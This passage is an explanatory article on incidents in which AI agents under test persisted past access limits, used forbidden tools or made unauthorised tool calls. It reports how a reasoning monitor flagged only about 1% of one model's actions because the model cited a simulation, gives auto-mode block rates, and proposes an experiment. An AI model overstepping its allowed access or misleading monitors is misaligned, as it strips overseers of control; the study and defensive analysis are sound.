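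Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment. It calls one "biased reasoning", where the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and the other "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It found no sign that the models tried to hide what had happened or pursued any goal beyond the assigned exercise.

### Belief, persistence and availability

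One explanation is that the models believed the label. This best fits the internal research model, which backed off in every replay when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none when the statement said the internet was simulated. But belief can't fully explain the behavior of Mythos 5, which often continued after acknowledging that its target might be real.

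If a false belief is the problem, a correct label would help, but someone has to know that the current label is wrong. The people who ran these tests thought the environment was closed, and their prompt described an access limit that did not exist. Anthropic believes a working limit would have prevented all four incidents.

Another explanation is that the models pursued the task regardless of what they believed. This explains much of Mythos 5's behaviour and why some models in *PropensityBench* used a tool they knew was forbidden. An easy precaution is to give the agent an acceptable way to stop. When Anthropic told the internal model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times, but the command didn't work. Better labels do little to restrain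 a model that persists anyway, so it needs access limits or a reviewer that can block its actions.

The models may also have assumed that having access to a system meant they were allowed to use it, which is close to the reasoning Opus 4.7 gave. *OverAct* (2026) found a milder form of this in everyday tasks. All seven models tested made more tool calls than the task authorised, with about 0.7 extra calls per task. The excess grew as the number of available tools rose from 4 to 24, then levelled off. Precise requests almost eliminated it, while vague ones led to 2.7 times the authorised scope. Extra calls are often harmless, though, and the model with the least excess also completed the fewest tasks.

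This explanation is the strongest argument for clearer labels, provided that they state what is off limits as well as what a tool does. It also strengthens the case for least privilege, which means giving a model only the tools it needs, because an unneeded tool adds an ability and can make it seem that the model is meant to use it.

An automatic reviewer can help under any of the three explanations, but the same false label can mislead it. Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on the incident records and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. The last figure may be low because auto mode has instructions not to block legitimate hacking exercises, and the record looked like one.

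A separate monitor that reads Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it treated the reasoning's references to a simulation as evidence that the activity was permitted. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. This supports the decision to hide Claude's own words from auto mode's classifier.

### Testing a title on its own

None of these studies changed only an agent's title. A suitable experiment would give every agent the same tools, permissions and tasks, and randomly assign it one of three titles, such as "Assistant", "Read-only auditor" or "Administrator". It would also vary one sentence of the instructions to allow a particular extra step, forbid it or not mention it. The agent should be able to finish the task without that step, unlike in *PropensityBench*.

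If the title "Administrator" changed behaviour only when the instructions didn't cover a step, models would be inferring their permissions from it, and a sentence stating those permissions would be enough to correct them. If it led agents to take a forbidden step, it would be overriding an explicit rule. The researchers should also ask separate copies of the model whether the step is allowed, to distinguish agents that misjudge their permissions from those that ignore them.

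To test the effect of availability, the researchers would show some agents that a connection to a colleague's database works and others that it fails, then ask both groups whether they may use the database. A working connection is not evidence of permission, so any difference in the answers would show that the models treat access as authorisation.

Each combination of title and sentence would need about 690 independent runs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in forbidden steps from 10% to 15%. Together, the nine combinations would take about 6,200 runs, fewer than the roughly 7,500 in the study by Qu and colleagues.
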